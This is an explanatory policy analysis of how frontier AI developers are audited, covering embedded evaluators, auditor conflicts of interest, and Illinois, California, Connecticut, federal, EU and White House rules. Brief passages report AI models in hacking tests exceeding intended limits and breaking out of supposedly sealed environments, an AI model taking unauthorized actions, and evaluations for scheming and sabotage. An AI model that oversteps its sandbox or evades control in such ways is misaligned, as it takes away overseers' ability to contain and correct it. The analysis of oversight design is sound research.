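Anthropic chose a commercial firm as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture would do the work, led by Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak to staff.

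Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. They already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if it damaged the relationship. In the Indian study of credit ratings, agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them.

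Accenture's many other clients give it more business to lose than a small AI evaluator has, which DeAngelo treats as a collateral bond against poor work. But this would make Accenture stricter only if those clients could find out that its evaluation was poor. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Some of the signatories may hope to win the work themselves, but the studies of payment support their concern.

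Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and METR was investigating Anthropic's hacking-test incidents in October. Maurice Chiodo objected to the company's right to redact under Dario Amodei's proposal, telling Krywko that a company which reserves that right in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. His view seems too strong, since publishing details of an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. A neutral person, rather than the company, could decide disputed redactions.

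Google gave METR access to an internal model for the *Frontier Risk Report* and signed the White House accord. No terms for an embedded program at Google appear to be public, so its approach cannot be compared with the other two.

### Incidents during Irregular's tests

The private evaluator Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities. In 2026, ITPro identified it as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said the test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

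OpenAI (2026) gave a somewhat different explanation on August 4. It said two external testing partners had identified incidents in which their test settings and controls, together with the models' growing abilities, let the models exceed the intended limits. One of the partners may have been AISI, whose July tests included unauthorized actions by an OpenAI model.

These accounts come from the developers and the press, not from Irregular. A developer has an interest in blaming a supplier rather than admitting that its own supervision was poor. Irregular may have set up a test badly, and its clients may also have failed to confirm that the test environment was secure before running powerful models in it.

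OpenAI says its partners identified the incidents, which suggests that the partners were willing to report problems. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing records of its own tests. If several developers depend on the same small firm, an error in the firm's test setup can affect all of them, so at least one organization that didn't design the test should check that setup.

### Goodfire's two roles

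At OpenAI, Goodfire's staff will use its software for looking inside models to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behavior. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's safety claims from those who add expertise or capacity to its internal testing. Much of Goodfire's work seems to be of the second kind. That work could improve OpenAI's models without providing an independent judgment of them. If Goodfire helped fix a model and later assessed that model, it would be judging its own work.

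Goodfire's owners might have another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, at least for now. But if a sale became possible again, upsetting OpenAI could cost its owners far more than a normal evaluation fee.

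### Does ownership explain the differences?

Ownership probably affects whether an evaluator can refuse payment. METR can turn down fees because donors support it, while a commercial firm eventually needs paying customers. Ownership may also affect which conflicts of interest arise. Goodfire's owners, for example, could sell the company to a developer.

The type of auditor explains much less about access and publication. METR was a nonprofit throughout 2026, but a change in its contract terms reduced what readers could learn. In the report on four companies, it could tell readers whether redactions had affected its conclusions. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, it couldn't reveal redactions on its own.

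The evaluators' findings are also hard to compare because Apollo and METR did different work when they examined GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and compares GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier versions. METR also used OpenAI's reports of internal incidents. The evaluators' findings could differ because of the tests or the evidence, even if both were equally skilled and honest.

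No published study compares a nonprofit, a for-profit firm and a government agency on the same task with the same access. METR and Redwood shared a task and had similar access at OpenAI, but both are nonprofits. Developers also choose whom to invite, and may give a difficult investigation to the evaluator they consider most capable or a narrow one to an evaluator they trust to be discreet.

The evaluators have had different models, amounts of time and permission to publish, and any of these could matter more than who owns the evaluator. The record therefore can't show that nonprofits find more problems than commercial firms or report a larger share of what they find. METR's public criticism of its own methods is a good sign, but it doesn't reveal how many problems METR missed. The incidents linked to Irregular don't show that commercial evaluators are more careless, because AISI also lost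 control of agents during a test.

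## Laws and proposals that decide who audits AI companies

OpenAI's outside assessors had to negotiate with the company over what they could see and publish. A law can set those terms for every developer. It can also specify who chooses the auditor and what happens to an auditor that does careless work.

Illinois and California have passed laws on private AI auditors, Connecticut has created a pilot program, and a bill in Congress would set up a national system. Other proposals would give the job to an industry-funded body or a federal agency. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on frontier models. The table compares these designs with the White House accord. For the industry body and the federal agency, it treats them as close copies of FINRA and the FAA, respectively.

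| Design | Who may audit | Who selects | Who pays | Who licenses or checks the auditor | Who gets the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Competent outsiders with no financial tie to the developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody | State officials and the public, with redactions | Possible fines for the developer |
| California laws (audits voluntary) | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | Developer | Developer | A state agency | Developer | Nothing automatic |
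| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Developer | Consumer-protection department | Unclear | No certificate to use in court |
| FRONTIER Act bill (largest developers) | Licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and some state attorneys general | Corrective action; emergency orders if catastrophe is imminent |
| Industry body like FINRA | The body's examiners | The body | Its members | A public regulator | The body | Fines, suspensions or bans |
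| Agency like the FAA | Agency staff and people it authorizes | Agency, with some delegation | Taxpayers and the companies | Congress and inspectors general | Agency | No approval |
| EU AI Act | Commission staff or appointed experts | Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission | Fines, or orders to fix or withdraw a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators | Developer | Not fixed | Nobody licenses them | Developer, and usually the Commission | Possible investigation |
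| White House accord | Any "auditor or evaluator" | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Unclear | No legal penalty |

Some of these rules concern an auditor's credentials, such as its license or its staff's expertise. Credentials should mainly help an auditor find problems. To make the auditor more willing to report them, a law has to change what it gains or loses by being honest.

### Illinois requires annual audits

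In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that the company complies with the law.

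The auditor needs no license, but it must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

The developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If the auditor writes a critical report, the rule on fees protects the first $1 million, but the other $4 million still depends on whether the developer rehires the auditor. The law therefore does almost nothing about DeAngelo's problem of future fees.

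The audit mostly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, but the company decides which AI abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, so it could pass by following a weak framework. But the same part of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably compare the company's public statements with its internal evidence. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

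For this work, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The access rules don't expressly give auditors a right to interview employees or run their own tests on a model, although Chiodo considers access to people more useful than access to documents.

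Employees may also be afraid to talk to auditors. The Illinois General Assembly protected employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it didn't list auditors among the recipients. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer might want clearer protection before telling an auditor that a monitor had been switched off.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can first redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. A company may not redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, but the law assigns no one to check the redactions.

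Mondaq reports that the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law allows fines for developers that skip the audit or break their own frameworks, but sets none for careless auditors.

Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which must list the people involved and describe their methods. If an accident later reveals something they missed, outsiders can find out who did the audit and perhaps why it failed. That gives auditors some reason to protect their reputations. The state's other rules for auditors mainly concern their credentials.

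### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The first, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general.

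A dishonest auditor in California could therefore lose its business, so it has more reason to be careful than an auditor under the Illinois law. But someone has to discover the dishonesty first. The agency doesn't have to repeat a sample of the work the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Few outsiders will know enough to complain. Auditors' employees might know enough, and the law bans retaliation against them for whistleblowing.

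An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bans auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. They can apply as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a job could still influence the report.

The law is stricter about people who move from a developer to an audit firm. According to Mondaq, the firm can't assign someone who was responsible for the audited work at the developer in the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't evaluate their own earlier work, so Goodfire couldn't do a covered audit of safeguards it had helped to repair.

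The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors with expertise in AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. The Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies and write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. An IVO may take payment at market rates from a company it assesses. It must send the state an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the report doesn't have to include its findings about any developer.

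BSA, the software industry's association, argued that California should decide where independent verification is needed before regulating the organizations that might provide it. It also warned that the state could favor particular testing methods before they were mature. The concern is reasonable because no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer, but waiting for agreement on methods would leave developers to judge auditors' competence for themselves.

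### The legal benefit of an audit under SB 813

California's original plan was to reward developers for getting certified. The reward shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature:

- In March 2025, a developer would have had immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
- By May 2025, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).
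- Under the signed law, an audit done to a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

Suppose a hospital sues a developer because the developer's AI agent shut down the hospital's computers. Under the first version, certification would have protected the developer from the lawsuit. Under the second, the hospital would have had to overcome a presumption that the developer was careful. Under the signed version, the developer can cite its audit in its defense, but the court can still find that it was careless.

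The signed text refers to the fact that an audit took place and doesn't require a good result, so the hospital's lawyers might also be able to use the provision, for example by showing that the auditor had warned about the flaw. Courts will have to settle what it means.

The weaker benefit gives developers less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor. Immunity could have been worth billions of dollars to a developer facing large lawsuits, and IVOs would have competed to sell it. The signed version probably avoids the worst of that competition, but developers can still shop for a favorable audit to show a court, because California's registry lists auditors, not their audits.

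Newsom soon sought faster and possibly stricter rules. His Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, told the Government Operations Agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, and moved the opening of the auditor registry to 2027. The agency had until November 16, 2026 to recommend whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. This added work would give auditors more to examine, but developers would still choose their auditors.

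### Connecticut's pilot

A law passed in spring 2026 lets Connecticut's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't fully protect it. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, calls this the furthest any state has gone with the idea. Newsom has since signed the version of California's SB 813 without immunity, so the essay's statement that the bill failed is out of date.

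The limit of five IVOs would make it easier for the department to watch each one closely, but it would also leave companies with few to choose from and make the department reluctant to withdraw an approval. The essay objects that developers typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them under laws like these.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the strongest threat against private auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced in July. It would require developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and practices were good enough.

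The IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This requires far more of an auditor than the Illinois law does, because a developer could not pass the audit just by following a weak plan.

An official in the Commerce Department would license IVOs after checking their methods, staff, funding and independence from the AI industry. The official would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. An IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored the recommendation.

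This could greatly change an auditor's incentives. An IVO that lost its license would lose every client at once, as in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The exception also rewards an auditor for reporting problems in writing. Cautious IVOs might list every conceivable weakness, which would protect their licenses but make the serious warnings harder to find.

It would also be hard to prove that an IVO had approved an unsafe model. A company could have an accident even though its risks were acceptable, or avoid one by luck. An IVO about to lose its license could argue that the official had underestimated the model's benefits. For the threat of losing a license to work, the Commerce Department would need staff who could reassess models before an accident happened.

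Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has done most to promote IVOs, praised the power to revoke licenses but wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses early. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious but less urgent finding might not meet that test.

The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 1 his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and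 its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Trahan's rewrite of the bill matters to Illinois because the original would have overridden state laws on auditing frontier developers, while the rewrite would override only those less strict than the federal rules. The rewrite would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

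### An industry body modeled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the industry set up a standards body modeled on FINRA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked on the idea, but Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has objected to it. The largest members could write rules that shut out smaller companies, as the makers of steel conduit did to their competitors.

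An examiner at such a body wouldn't lose a client by criticizing one developer, so this design would remove some of the pressure that private auditors face. But the body would still depend on its members' fees.

FINRA answers to the SEC, while no American agency has comparable authority over AI developers. The AI industry could copy FINRA's structure on its own, but Congress would probably have to create a public regulator to supervise the new body as the SEC supervises FINRA.

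### A federal agency modeled on the FAA

In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued for a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the FAA oversees aviation. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer also wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the newsletter amuse on X. He has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough.

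An agency like the FAA wouldn't compete for contracts, and developers would need its approval to release a model. This would give them a strong reason to cooperate, because refusing access would delay their products.

The agency would need many more people than CAISI has. Stein and colleagues estimated that checking AI as intensively as aircraft are checked would take 600 to 900 audit staff. If each cost $250,000 a year, Congress would have to provide roughly $150 million to $225 million annually, at least 15 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

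If Congress didn't provide the money, the agency would probably delegate work to the developers' own employees, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX. A law could instead require the agency to do the most critical tests itself, with its own staff or outside experts it hired.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act already lets the government choose the evaluator. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to a model's source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market.

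The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

The AI Office can carry out these evaluations only to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of serious harm across the EU) or when a developer's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies with the law. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to systemic risks. The inspections in Gujarat suggested that targeted checks make good use of scarce staff, but such checks could miss problems at a developer that nobody suspects.

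The EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice for regular outside testing. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because few organizations have the necessary skills, and a developer might also have trouble finding an evaluator if it offers too little time or access.

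The developer still chooses these evaluators, but the Commission may test the same model. A lenient report would do little to protect the developer if the Commission's experts then found a flaw and the Commission fined the company. This gives developers a reason to hire careful evaluators, much as companies selling shares may want an auditor that investors trust. The incentive will be weak if the AI Office rarely uses its power to test models. The Commission could strengthen the incentive by publicly retesting a few models each year, including some chosen at random.

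### The White House accord

The White House accord has four layers: internal controls on how models behave, a team inside the company that monitors safety, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no law penalizes a company for ignoring it.

On December 3, 2026, officials met company representatives and set dates for some of these steps. CNA reported the following schedule:

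- By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

The auditor is therefore due a month before the minimum standards. It could point out gaps early. But if it helps design the controls and then judges them, it will be checking its own work, which California's law bans registered auditors from doing.

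No company appears to have named an auditor specifically for the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic may count the work of their embedded evaluators toward the promise, although none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

The accord does not require auditors to have any credentials or protect them from dismissal. Its main effect on their incentives may come from publicity, if companies announce whom they hired and outsiders can compare the reports. The board committee could also help if it chose the auditor instead of the managers responsible for the models, though its members would still work for the company being audited.

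### Letting a public body appoint the auditor

All of the American laws on private auditors let the developer choose its auditor. The most direct remedy is for a public body to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. Illinois could do this with a fairly small change, because it will already be charging large developers for the cost of running its law. The state could add the cost of audits to that charge and pay the auditors itself.

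The most serious objection is that politicians could use this power to choose auditors who suit them. The Trump administration's quick removal of CAISI's new director suggests this risk is real. A government could also assign a hostile auditor to a developer it dislikes.

Choosing auditors by lot would limit this danger, although somebody would still have to decide who qualified for the draw. The pool could also be very small. If five organizations were able to audit a frontier developer and three had business ties to it, only two could enter the draw. Appointment by a public body therefore depends on having more qualified auditors than currently exist, or on letting the existing ones work for several developers under strict confidentiality rules.

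*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied audits in finance, environmental regulation and health care, and proposed an audit oversight board for AI that would accredit auditors and set standards for their work. It could supervise auditors even if developers continued to choose them, as the PCAOB does in finance.

The board would find it hard to judge an audit without detailed standards like those PCAOB inspectors use. It might have to settle for checking that auditors had qualified staff and followed their own procedures, which would improve their credentials more than their honesty. It could do more by repeating some tests and planting known flaws in models, then removing auditors that missed or concealed too many. But it would then need its own access to developers' models and some of the same scarce experts that auditors want to hire.

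### Compulsory insurance

The essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI proposes making insurers, rather than developers, the main customers of auditors. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would assess the risks before setting a price. An insurer that ignored a dangerous flaw might have to pay for the damage, so it would want to hire an honest evaluator. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

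This would change incentives more than a license does, at least for harms that an insurer can afford. The main difficulty is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $1 million a year. It wouldn't spend $5 million on an audit that removed the risk, even though the audit would be worth far more than that to the public.

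Insurers also have few past AI accidents to learn from, and they pay only when the developer is legally responsible. They could keep their evaluators' findings secret unless the law required disclosure to a regulator. Compulsory insurance would therefore work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers, than for a disaster that could bankrupt both the developer and its insurer.
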